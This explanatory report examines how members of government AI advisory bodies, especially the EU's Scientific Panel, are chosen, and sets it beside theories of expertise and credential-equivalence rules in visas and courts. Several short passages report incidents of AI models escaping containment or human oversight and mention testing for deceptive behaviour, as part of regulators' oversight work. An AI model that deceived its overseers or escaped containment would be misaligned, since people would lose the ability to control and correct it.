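# Who should sit on government AI advisory bodies: AI engineers, domain experts and the test of qualification

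## What AI advisory bodies do and why their membership is disputed

An AI advisory body is a group that a public authority appoints to assess evidence about artificial intelligence or recommend action. It cannot make binding rules. Several began work in 2026. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI first met in March, the European Union filled a 60-member expert panel in June, and the governor of California named four advisers in September. The White House also appointed new members to its general science council in March, mostly technology executives.

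People disagree about who should sit on these bodies, partly because there are quite different ways to know AI. A builder has designed, trained or engineered a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, usually inside a company. An evaluator has tested what such a system can do or how it behaves. A domain expert specialises in a field that AI affects, such as medicine, biology, labour economics or law. The appointing authority, which is the person or office that picks the members, has to decide how many of each to take and what record proves that a candidate knows the subject.

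### Advisers, regulators, auditors and stakeholder forums

Under American federal rules, a committee is advisory if the President or an agency sets it up or uses it to obtain advice or recommendations. The rules, eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), exclude groups whose work is mainly operational, such as "making or implementing Government decisions or policy". In Britain, under the government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), committees help departments find, interpret and weigh scientific information. Ministers then decide, and may have reasons other than the science. Some bodies make no recommendations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) describes a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations that gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy.

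The European Union has a regulator, an expert panel and a stakeholder body for AI. The regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, began enforcing the EU's AI Act alongside national authorities on 2 August 2026. The expert panel, called the Scientific Panel, advises the office. Under *Article 68* of the Act, its experts may warn of systemic risks from general-purpose models, advise on how to classify a model and help develop tests, but the AI Office handles enforcement. For example, the Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents involving loss of control of models.

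Members of the EU's Advisory Forum bring the views of people and firms affected by the AI Act, whereas panel members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone. The European Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications across industry, civil society and academia. Article 67 of the Act requires the membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests.

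An auditor examines one company at a time, and more closely than an advisory body does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define the job as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and judging its practices against relevant standards, with access to non-public material such as model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. An advisory body usually has no right to such access and works mostly from what others have published or agreed to show it, so its advice depends a good deal on what its members already know.

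Governments disagree about whether industry knowledge helps or harms an adviser's objectivity. The UK's nutrition committee, SACN, says in its code of practice (2023) that it includes members with technical expertise from industry for the sake of objectivity. Article 68 of the EU AI Act also requires objectivity, but its independence rule excludes anyone with ties to an AI provider.

Appointments in the United States have prompted the same argument. FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel* lists the first 13 people whom President Trump named to his science council in March 2026. Nearly all are founders, heads or funders of technology companies, among them Meta, Oracle, Google and Nvidia. R&D World's *A science council without scientists* quotes an objection from Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group: "What they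 lack in scientific credentials, they make up for in conflicts of interest." It counts one academic among the 13, whereas 20 of the 30 members under President Biden belonged to the National Academies. In California, by contrast, three of the governor's four advisers are professors, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), and the fourth was an early product leader at Google and Twitter.

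Jones complains about both credentials and money, and a candidate can fail on either one alone. Neither published list describes anyone as having trained a frontier system, which is a different experience from running a company that trains models.

Bodies that answer to many governments must also balance political and scientific needs. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He adds that institutions lose their authority when they fail to maintain this balance.

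### What a builder, an evaluator and a domain expert each know

Suppose a health ministry asks its advisers whether hospitals should use an AI tool that reads chest scans and flags possible lung cancers.

Someone who built the tool knows what shaped its behaviour, including which hospitals supplied the training scans, who labelled them, and what the team tried and dropped. If nearly all the scans came from two makes of scanner, the builder knows that the tool may work less well on scans from a third. Little of this information reaches outsiders. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

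An evaluator knows how easily a test can mislead, because the same general-purpose model can do well or badly depending on its instructions, the tools it may use and whether it may reason at length before answering. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests frontier systems, found that on some tasks these choices affected the results much more than a change of model version did. An evaluator assessing the scan tool would ask whether its training set had contained any of the test scans and how it performs on blurred or badly positioned images.

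The domain expert here is a radiologist, who knows what a score means in a hospital. Suppose the tool catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans. On a test set in which half the scans show cancer, nine flags in ten are right. In a screening programme where one person in a hundred has cancer, 1,000 scans produce 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, so about one flag in twelve is right. This arithmetic takes no medical training, but the radiologist knows which of these situations the hospital is in, what a needless biopsy does to a patient, and whether tired colleagues will stop checking scans the tool hasn't flagged.

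One person can fill more than one of these roles. For example, a radiologist may have helped to train the tool. Builders and radiologists can both have interests at stake, since a builder may own shares in the company and a radiologist may fear for the profession.

### Contributory and interactional expertise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans introduced terms for these differences in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). Contributory expertise is knowing enough to contribute to the work of a field. Interactional expertise is knowing enough to analyse that work and discuss it competently with the people who do it, without being able to do it oneself. Collins is an example of the second. According to a review in *American Scientist*, his long study of physicists searching for gravitational waves left him able to discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, though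 he can't perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

Collins and Evans take their main example from the fells of Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated grazing land. Brian Wynne, who studied the episode, found that local farmers knew a great deal about how hill sheep and rainwater behave there. The farmers had no formal qualifications, but they had decades of experience with sheep near a nuclear plant. Collins and Evans class them as contributory experts who in some respects knew more than the government's scientists. The scientists were reluctant to take their advice.

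Collins and Evans draw three theses from the case. Two groups can combine what they know even if only one has interactional expertise in the other's field. That group must then take responsibility for combining the knowledge. The other group should have a representative who understands the first group's language well enough to make sure the result is honest. For the scan tool, this would mean the radiologist need not learn to train a neural network if the engineers have learned enough radiology to ask the right questions (or the reverse). Collins and Evans argue from case histories, though, and someone would have to test whether committees work this way.

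They also move the boundary of expertise so that it separates specialists, with or without certificates, from everyone else. A scientist therefore has no special authority outside their own specialism. On this view, a professor of computer science who has never worked with frontier systems has less standing on a frontier AI panel than their title suggests, while an engineer without a degree may have more. Critics think the scheme counts too many people as experts. *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins refines the category to put activists, journalists, critics and some science administrators on an equal footing. The same worry applies to AI, where many people talk fluently about the subject and outsiders struggle to tell which of them are competent.

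### How a non-expert can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a general problem of this. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can be justified in trusting one expert over a rival while remaining a novice. The novice cannot simply check the claims, because many of them are what Goldman calls esoteric: only someone with the expertise can tell whether they are true. He lists five kinds of evidence that may still help:

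- the arguments the experts give, and how well they answer each other
- agreement from further experts
- appraisals by people who judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

None is safe by itself. A novice can notice that one side keeps meeting objections and the other does not, but a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. Numbers mislead when the extra experts merely follow the first. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. If expert X believes a hypothesis H, the weight of that evidence is the ratio

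P(X believes H, given H is true) / P(X believes H, given H is false).

If expert Y agrees, the novice multiplies this by

P(Y believes H, given X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given X does and H is false).

If Y is equally likely to follow X whether or not H is true, the second ratio equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that X believes H 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. X's belief then multiplies the odds of H by 4. Agreement from an equally reliable, independent Y raises the factor to 16, but agreement from a hundred people who simply follow X leaves it at 4. Likewise, three candidates from one laboratory or school of thought may provide little more evidence than one.

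On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap could partly reflect which drugs companies choose to study, but a novice would be foolish to ignore it. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess now may become easy for anyone to check later. For example, few people can calculate the date of a distant eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day.

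A minister or official choosing members for an AI panel faces the same problem as Goldman's novice. Officials who could judge for themselves who understands frontier systems would have much less need of a panel. They therefore rely on degrees, publications, references and declarations of interest, which correspond to the kinds of evidence Goldman describes. Under the British code, a committee's chair, its secretariat and the department's chief scientific adviser agree in advance on the expertise the committee needs. This relies on other people to judge expertise, but whoever chose the adviser faced the same problem. Track records are thin where they would help most, because a frontier system may be only a few months old and some of the feared harms have never happened. The official is slightly worse off than the novice, who has at least heard two experts disagree about a specific question,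 because members are appointed before anyone knows which questions will divide the panel.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that the five criteria can help a novice identify experts. It takes expertise in a field to tell whether its members agree for good reasons or are copying one another, and well-prepared debaters can seem more convincing than real experts. He argues that people do use the criteria, but only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. If Levy is right, whether an office appoints well depends on how good its existing contacts are, and an office with bad contacts won't discover the problem by applying the criteria.

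### Peer review and what appears without it

A list of peer-reviewed papers is probably the most familiar credential an applicant can offer. In peer review, a journal editor or conference committee sends a manuscript to a few specialists in the same field. These reviewers, usually unpaid and often anonymous, recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. They assess whether the methods suit the question, the conclusions follow from the results and the authors know the earlier work. They seldom rerun the experiments or check the raw data, so they can miss fraud and coding errors. In Goldman's terms, peer review is another case of asking other experts, and it has the same weaknesses.

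Journals can also publish results that are already out of date, which matters a great deal in AI. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 medical publications on language models from January 2023 to June 2026. Among randomised trials where the model could be identified, the median trial had tested a model released 21 months before the trial's publication. For preprints, which authors post without waiting for review, the figure was three months. Half of the trials that named a model did not specify the version.

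The paper attributes the trials' lag to the choice of model rather than to slow review. About 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of model families still in development, trials lagged no further behind than other designs. That comparison includes only 22 trials, so slow review may still play some part.

Gringras and Salahshoor found a similar lag across medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. In 12,668 academic papers, the median model scored 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of testing on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated their test date. Estimated dates may have inflated the larger figure somewhat, or researchers who record dates may also tend to test newer models. About half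 of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. An official who reads only abstracts could get a fairly wrong idea of what current systems can do.

Much knowledge of frontier AI first appears as institutional work, meaning reports, test results and technical documents that companies, government institutes and research organisations issue without journal or conference peer review. The people who can examine a model before its release mostly work for the developer or by agreement with it, and their findings are most useful around the release date, which is too soon for journal review. Such work is up to date and draws on close knowledge of the system, but it is also selective. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. Peer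 review would not fix this, because reviewers see only what authors submit.

People who build or evaluate AI systems may apply with many company reports and few journal papers, while academics may have the opposite. Some appointing authorities use an equivalence clause, which lets experience or other work stand in for a degree or publication record. The EU panel's "PhD or equivalent experience" is an example. Someone must still decide what counts as equivalent.

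### Three questions

It is unsettled whether people who build and evaluate AI systems improve a government's assessment of AI. They know things that outsiders do not, but many have worked for, or been close to, the companies whose products the panel must assess. Settling the question would take cases where panels with and without such members reached conclusions that could later be checked.

A panel can include both technical and domain experts, such as an engineer and a radiologist, and still learn little from either, much as the scientists in Cumbria could have consulted the farmers but did not listen to them. It is unclear whether the number of seats for each specialism matters more than how the members work together.

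Who judges a candidate's record, and by what standard, determines how much a journal paper counts relative to a company's test report and whether years spent building or testing systems can replace a doctorate. The decision usually falls to an office that cannot fully judge the work itself.

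## The European Union's Scientific Panel: a PhD "or equivalent experience" and no ties to AI providers

The European Union has published its rules for choosing the AI experts on its Scientific Panel, which was created by Article 68 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's maximum size, nationality rules and working methods. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), which closed on 14 September 2025, lists what applicants had to prove. More than 1,000 people applied, according to a spokesman for a Czech university with two members on the panel, quoted in Metro.cz's *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci*. The Commission announced the 60 members it had chosen on 1 June 2026. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission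 may renew.

Besides advising the AI Office on general-purpose models, the panel helps national market surveillance authorities, which police AI products on sale in each country. Members can also act without a request. Their strongest power is to warn the AI Office of a systemic risk through a "qualified alert", which requires a simple majority of the panel, or 31 votes when all 60 seats are full. *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had argued for this threshold over a higher one because an alert doesn't automatically lead to any measure against a company.

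The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. The member leading a task makes the request, which needs the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office may still refuse it.

### What applicants had to prove

To be eligible under the call, candidates needed "A PhD in a relevant area OR equivalent experience". They also needed "professional experience and proven scientific impact" in AI research or the study of AI's effects, and had to demonstrate "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models".

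The call does not define "equivalent" or "impact". It does not specify how many years of experience would match a doctorate, or whether that experience must resemble research. Courts and immigration authorities have developed rules for such comparisons, but the call uses none of them. "Impact" could mean journal citations, a benchmark that every large developer now runs, or a test result that led a company to delay a release.

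The phrase "or equivalent experience" applies only to the PhD, not to the requirement of "proven scientific impact". Someone without a PhD whose best work is in company reports could therefore satisfy the Commission that their experience is equivalent and still fail the scientific impact requirement.

Applicants sent a CV, preferably no longer than four pages, and up to two pages on their motivation. The Commission could ask for publications later. Applicants could also attach a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise. This is one of Goldman's kinds of evidence, appraisal by others, and is presumably easier to get for someone a ministry already knows.

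Few people had tested frontier systems for long by 2025, so a strict definition of "equivalent experience" might have excluded most of them. But the loose wording means outsiders can't tell whether the Commission treated similar candidates alike.

The AI Office is trying to be more exact about the outside evaluators who test the riskiest general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop in July 2026 where experts from 19 organisations discussed a draft system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. Evaluators should have domain expertise and testing skills, and be free of managerial, financial or operational influence from the company whose model they test. Panel members are not scored this way, though the office could adapt the idea for the next call.

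### Eight areas, none of them model-building

Each candidate had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas. Judged by the examples in the call, they divide roughly like this:

| Area | Examples | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Benchmarks, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), economic impact, fundamental rights | Mixed |
| Risk assessment methods | Risk modelling, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) | Mixed |
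| Technical mitigations | Safety training, filters, watermarks | Technical |
| Misuse and deployment risks | Biological and nuclear risks, manipulation, discrimination, public health | Domain |
| Cyber offence | Finding and exploiting software flaws, attacks on infrastructure | Mixed |
| Security of AI companies | Theft or leaks of model weights | Technical |
| Emergent risks | Deceptive behaviour, self-replication, loss of control | Technical |
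| Measuring compute | Computing power used in training, checks on companies' figures | Technical |

Four areas are mainly technical. One is mainly a matter of domain knowledge, but it would take several people to cover because it includes nuclear weapons, epidemics and discrimination law. The call reserves no seats for any area, so the list does not determine the panel's mix of expertise. The Future of Life Institute had asked for proportionate representation across fields, with enough technical depth to evaluate advanced models. The adopted regulation requires the expertise to be multidisciplinary and up to date but sets no proportions.

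The call does not list training frontier models as a separate area of expertise, although the institute had put model architectures and training methods first on its proposed list. Someone who builds models has to qualify through a related area, such as safety training or measuring compute.

Domain experts face a different difficulty, because the Act requires "scientific or technical expertise in the field of AI" (quoted from Springlex's *Article 68 Scientific panel of independent experts*). The regulation also admits sociotechnical expertise and knowledge of AI's impacts. The call falls between the two, since it is for people who know chemical or biological risks where these meet general-purpose AI. A toxicologist who has studied what chatbots reveal about poisons fits well, but one who has studied only poisons probably doesn't, even if the panel's engineers could supply the rest. In Collins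 and Evans's terms, the call favours domain experts who already have some interactional expertise in AI.

### Jobs, contracts and shares

The call and the regulation have different independence rules. The call bars candidates from being employed by a provider or "in a contractual relationship with" one, either when they apply or at any time during the term. The regulation's rule applies only during the term, and its reference to employment and contracts is followed by the words "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

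Read literally, the call would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, because a subscription is a contract with a provider. The regulation's extra words let the Commission ignore such minor contracts. They might also let it accept a more substantial contract that it considers harmless, such as a few days of paid red teaming. But the grammar is ambiguous, and the words may only explain why the ban exists.

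The difference in timing matters more for builders. An engineer willing to resign on appointment would satisfy the regulation, but the call required them to resign before applying. For the 2026 panel, that meant giving up a job more than eight months before the Commission announced the results, with perhaps a one in seventeen chance of a seat if the Czech figure is right.

Past ties don't exclude anyone automatically. Applicants must declare:

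- jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts in the past five years with organisations that have an interest in the panel's field
- research support from such organisations in the same period, including support to the applicant's institution
- current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company, or enough shares for 5% of the votes
- relevant patents, public advocacy and the interests of a spouse, parents or children

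Commission staff then decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the candidate, or appoint the person but exclude them from particular meetings, drafting work or votes. Anyone who refuses to fill in the form is ineligible.

In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), two staff members of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties urged the Commission to eliminate conflicts of interest instead of managing them. They said experts with conflicts could join the Advisory Forum. They also warned that AI companies could successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, and cited a pharmaceutical case from March 2024. The legal point is good, because a company facing an adverse decision has good reason to search the panel for a member with ties to a rival. But they also endorsed a remark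 that truly neutral academic experts are increasingly rare, which is hard to reconcile with their assurance that the Commission would easily find enough of them.

Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act negotiations, takes nearly the opposite view. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), he writes that the best people in AI often have research grants, red-teaming contracts or policy work from industry. He thinks this is acceptable if a decent number of members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. The actual rules apply to each person separately, banning current jobs and contracts and leaving everything else to case-by-case judgement. Drug and vaccine committees offer better evidence on whether such ties distort advice than either side of this dispute does.

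### Four invented candidates

A computer science professor who has published on traffic forecasting for twenty years and has never worked with a frontier system would meet the doctorate requirement. The papers would probably count as impact on AI research, since the call does not require the research to concern frontier models. The professor would also need expertise in one of the eight areas, and risk assessment methods might qualify. That expertise must be up to date, which is the only real obstacle. The professor would declare a company grant to the department on the form, but the grant need not prevent an appointment.

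An evaluator without a doctorate is much less certain to qualify. Suppose she has spent five years at a nonprofit measuring how far models can help with cyberattacks, and has written a dozen reports but no journal article. She has the expertise the panel needs, but her eligibility depends on how the Commission interprets "equivalent" and "impact". Whether she counts as independent depends on who holds the contract for her work. If her employer tests models under a contract with a developer, the ban on candidates having such contracts doesn't clearly apply to her. If she does the same tests as a freelancer under her own contract, the call excludes her.

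Suppose an engineer left a frontier developer a year ago and still holds €200,000 of its shares. He must declare both the job and the shares. Selling the shares would remove the financial interest but not the employment history. He may also still be bound by a confidentiality agreement, which is a contract with a provider. Taken literally, the call would exclude him because of that agreement, but the regulation gives the Commission discretion. His most important work may be in internal documents that he can't show anyone, which makes scientific impact hard to prove. If the Commission appoints him with restrictions, it will probably keep him away from questions about his former employer, where he has the most to contribute.

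An engineer who still works at the same company is ineligible, whatever her expertise. An engineer at a small firm that sells software for reading dental X-rays is also ineligible, because the ban covers providers of any AI system, even though the panel deals mainly with general-purpose models. Both could apply to the Advisory Forum or speak at one of the panel's thematic hearings, which the chair may ask the Secretariat to organise if at least three members want one.

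So the professor has the easiest route to a seat, even though he knows the least about frontier systems. The Commission does not have to prefer him, but it could easily justify choosing him under the rules.

### Who got the seats

According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, and the others come from independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing and industry among the panel's areas of experience, but gives no numbers.

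ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, has announced that ten of its people are on the panel. The Institute for Technology and Humanity at Cambridge has announced that three current and two former members of the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence are on it too. One of them is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the panel nominated as its chair. The two groups may overlap, so together they may include fewer than 15 people.

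At least two members have worked as evaluators. Mantas Mazeika contributed to WMDP, a benchmark for measuring and reducing malicious use of AI, according to his employer, the Center for AI Safety, which announced his appointment (CAIS 2026). Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour. At least one member, Jacob Hilton, is a former builder who worked at OpenAI on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Domain experts include Michèle Finck, a law professor, and Jakub Growiec, an economist. Each group surely has more members, but the announcements are too uneven to support a full count.

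Some members, such as Walter Quattrociocchi, could reasonably count as either technical or domain experts. He is a professor of computer science in Rome, and Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI* describes his years of research on disinformation and political polarisation.

The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had also hired outside specialists, including the testing organisation METR, to help its regulators spot signs of models escaping human oversight. This makes a shortage of evaluators on the panel less serious, but it doesn't replace the knowledge of people who train the models.

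### What nationality does to 60 seats

The nationality rules cover 30 countries: the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each should have between one and three nationals on the panel. Nationals of these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 out of 60.

If all 30 countries have a qualified candidate, the minimum of one each takes up 30 seats. At least 18 more must go to the same countries, within the limit of three each. Germany, with about 84 million people, can have at most three members, while Malta, with just over half a million, should have one.

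The Commission may depart from the minimum if a country has no applicant who meets the criteria, or if the panel would otherwise lack sufficient coverage of the relevant expertise. The four-fifths rule has no exception, and the limit of three looks firmer than the minimum because a recital to the regulation says it applies "in any event".

The published list shows that the Commission chose at least one member from each of the 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway, but none from Liechtenstein. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have three members, the limit, and sixteen countries have one. Nationals of these 30 countries hold 49 seats. The other 11 seats, one short of the maximum, went to people from elsewhere, including two each from Britain, Canada and the United States.

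Zenner had urged the Commission to use the exception. He says governments, whose approval the regulation needed, pressed for the quotas. He doubts that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus can each supply someone ready to deal with advanced AI. In his view, earlier European expert groups had too many AI generalists who did not work closely with the technology. He wanted outside evaluators and people in their twenties and thirties.

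The Future of Life Institute supported the minimum of one member per country to give fair representation and prevent a few countries from dominating. It also wanted room for foreigners, since expertise on AI risk is scarce everywhere, and saw a reserved majority as a guarantee that Europeans would have the casting vote on alerts. The minimum also has a practical argument in its favor, because national authorities will call on the panel for help and may find it easier to trust and use a body that includes someone who knows their country.

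The rules go by members' nationality, not where they work, which partly answers Zenner's worry about small countries. Two of the three Italians work in Britain, at Oxford and Cambridge, and a small country can likewise fill its seat with a national who works at a leading laboratory abroad. The same rule means that three members from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany take up three of the 12 places for outsiders, because they are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese.

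Nobody outside the Commission can say how much expertise the panel lost because of the quotas. The best evidence would be the reserve list of candidates who met the criteria but got no seat, which the regulation does not require the Commission to publish. If the list includes many experienced evaluators from Germany or the United States, the panel lost a lot of expertise.

### Three people to a task

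For each task, the Commission may appoint two contributors and a rapporteur, who leads the work. When choosing them, it consults the chair and considers expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and security. The panel therefore does much of its work in teams of three, and the choice of those three can matter more than who sits on the full panel.

Suppose ten of the 60 members were evaluators and the Commission drew each team by lot. The chance of a team with no evaluator would be the number of ways to choose three people from the other 50, divided by the number of ways to choose three from all 60:

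C(50,3) / C(60,3) = 19,600 / 34,220 ≈ 0.57

If teams were chosen at random, more than half would have no evaluator. The Commission doesn't choose them that way, and a panel with a single evaluator could assign that person to every testing question until the workload became too much. Good assignment can therefore make up for having few experts on the list, though even a strong list can be wasted if its members are assigned badly.

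The Future of Life Institute had proposed that contributors have expertise complementary to the rapporteur's. On a question about biological weapons, this might pair a biologist with someone who tests models. The adopted regulation does not require complementary expertise, so three machine-learning professors could lawfully handle the question alone. Because the Commission controls assignments, it usually picks who drafts the advice it receives, although members can start work on their own initiative.

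Confidentiality makes the small team even more important, because only the rapporteur and contributors may see information that a company provides at the panel's request. The other 57 members may then have to vote on an alert without having read the key documents. Much like Goldman's novice, they would have to decide whether to trust the three colleagues who have.

### The panel's work since June 2026

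The panel has already influenced enforcement. After its special meeting in October on loss-of-control incidents, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every instance in which a model broke out of containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessments and security practices as a result. Drafting such questions well takes some knowledge of how developers contain and monitor models, so evaluators and former builders should be useful.

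The members first met in person on 23 November. They were still settling the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and other socio-technical risks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. The panel therefore does not yet have a body of opinions by which to judge the selection of its members. The Secretariat must publish the panel's opinions, except for trade secrets and other sensitive material. The Future of Life Institute had wanted it to name the drafters of each opinion as well, but the Secretariat does not have to. Without those names, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether teams with evaluators or domain experts do better work.

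## How courts and immigration authorities treat experience as equal to credentials

The Commission left "equivalent experience" undefined in its call for the AI panel. Other public bodies must also decide whether someone without the usual credential knows enough, and some have written down how they do it. EU countries count years of work when they issue the Blue Card, a residence permit. American immigration officers use a list of types of evidence, and accept substitutes where an item doesn't suit the applicant's job. American judges look at how an expert reached an opinion before they let a jury hear it. Like Goldman's novice, all of them must judge expertise they lack, although none of them is choosing an adviser.

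To see how far their methods differ, suppose an evaluator has a bachelor's degree in computer science, no doctorate and no journal publications. She has spent the past four years testing frontier systems at an institute, which has issued six of her reports.

### Three years of work for a three-year degree

The European Union's Blue Card is for highly qualified workers from outside the EU. Directive 2021/1883 (*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2021) sets its rules. Applicants normally need a qualification that takes at least three years of higher education. Managers of information and communications technology (ICT) services and ICT professionals can instead show three years of relevant experience gained within the seven years before they apply.

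According to the preamble, three years of work should count as equal to a bachelor's degree because the degree takes at least three years. The preamble also cites rapid changes in technology and a shortage of ICT staff. The work must have been at a level comparable to higher education, which leaves officials some discretion. Other occupations require five years of experience, which counts only where national law provides for it.

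The evaluator has a degree, but her four years of experience would be enough without it, and nobody would need to read her reports. The directive uses an international classification of occupations that counts software testers as ICT professionals, and her job is close to theirs. A biologist at the same institute who writes the test questions about dangerous viruses would fall into a different group, and four years of experience without a degree would not be enough for him in any country.

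The same reasoning is harder to apply to a doctorate. In much of Europe a doctorate takes three or four years, so her four years would match it. But most doctoral students there first spend one or two years on a master's degree, and if the appointing authority counts that time too, she needs four to six years. Even with a fixed rate, someone still has to decide which years of study the work must replace.

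As another safeguard, the directive requires applicants to have a contract or binding job offer for at least six months, at a salary no lower than the national average. An employer must therefore think the person is worth paying for, which is separate evidence of skill. An advisory panel that copied only the three-year rule would lack this check.

Countries have also been slow to apply the rule. The European Commission's *EU Blue Card* page gives 18 November 2023 as the deadline for putting the directive into national law. France adopted the three-year route only in 2026, according to Business Standard's *France Work Visa Update*, and left its authorities to specify which occupations qualify. The Commission must review the EU list regularly, and its first report is due in November 2026.

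### Eight kinds of proof, and substitutes for them

The American O-1A visa is for people with "extraordinary ability" in science, education, business or athletics. The immigration agency, USCIS, explains the test in its policy manual. Under USCIS's *Chapter 4* (2025), in the version that stood in August 2025, a person without a major prize such as a Nobel must meet at least three of eight criteria:

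- recognised prizes for excellence
- membership of associations that demand outstanding achievements
- published material about the person's work
- judging the work of others
- original contributions of major significance
- scholarly articles
- a critical or essential role in a distinguished organisation
- high pay

Journal papers are the obvious evidence for only one of these criteria, so a person can qualify without any. Some of the agency's examples suit people who work on AI. A fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence may meet the membership criterion. Contributing software or data to a shared repository can count as an original contribution, given evidence of significant impact. *Practice Alert* (2025), from the immigration lawyers' association AILA, links the January 2025 revision of the guidance to an executive order on clearer immigration routes for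 experts in AI and other critical technologies. The revision added examples of evidence for these fields, according to EIG Law's *USCIS Updates Policy Manual Guidance on O-1 Nonimmigrants of Extraordinary Ability*.

If a criterion does not readily apply to someone's occupation, the employer or agent who files the petition may offer "comparable evidence". The petitioner has to explain why the criterion fits badly and why the substitute is comparable. For example, a person in industry might offer a presentation at a major trade show in place of a scholarly article. Officers will not accept a substitute if the criterion suits the job and the person simply failed to meet it. USCIS has said since 2020 that a petitioner who uses substitutes must still present three categories of evidence, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS issues policy alert updating guidance on O visas*.

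A petition that meets three criteria must still pass a second step, in which the officer weighs all the evidence and decides whether the person has sustained acclaim and is among the small percentage at the very top of the field.

The evaluator's six reports might stand in for scholarly articles. Her petitioner would argue that journals don't suit the work because a testing institute has to issue results within weeks. An officer could reply that other evaluators publish at conferences and she hasn't. She would still need to meet two more criteria. If the institute has a distinguished reputation, a detailed letter from its director might show that her role was critical. Wide use of her tests by developers might show a major contribution. But four years and six reports don't establish any of that, and on those facts alone USCIS would probably refuse the visa.

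A panel has no reason to set so high a standard, but it could use the same structure by naming several kinds of proof and inviting candidates to propose substitutes. A candidate who understands a test report would then have to explain why it matters, rather than leaving that to an official who may not understand it.

### Judges who examine the method

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness in a US federal court can qualify as an expert through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", so the evaluator's lack of a doctorate would not exclude her. The judge would then decide whether her opinion is reliable, which is a harder test to meet.

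The leading case concerned two children with serious birth defects, whose families blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for nausea in pregnancy. The families' experts had strong credentials. One, Shanna Swan, had a doctorate in statistics from Berkeley and ran a section of California's health department that investigated the causes of birth defects. An appeals court still rejected the experts' reanalysis of earlier studies, partly because it had not been peer reviewed.

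In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that scientific evidence need not have won "general acceptance" before a jury can hear it, and told trial judges to check that the evidence is reliable. Justice Blackmun's opinion suggested considering whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often the technique gives wrong answers, what standards govern its use, and whether other specialists accept it. He did not treat publication as essential, because some sound work is too new or interests too few people to have been published. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court, which applied the new test in 1995 and excluded the families' experts again, so the families still lost.

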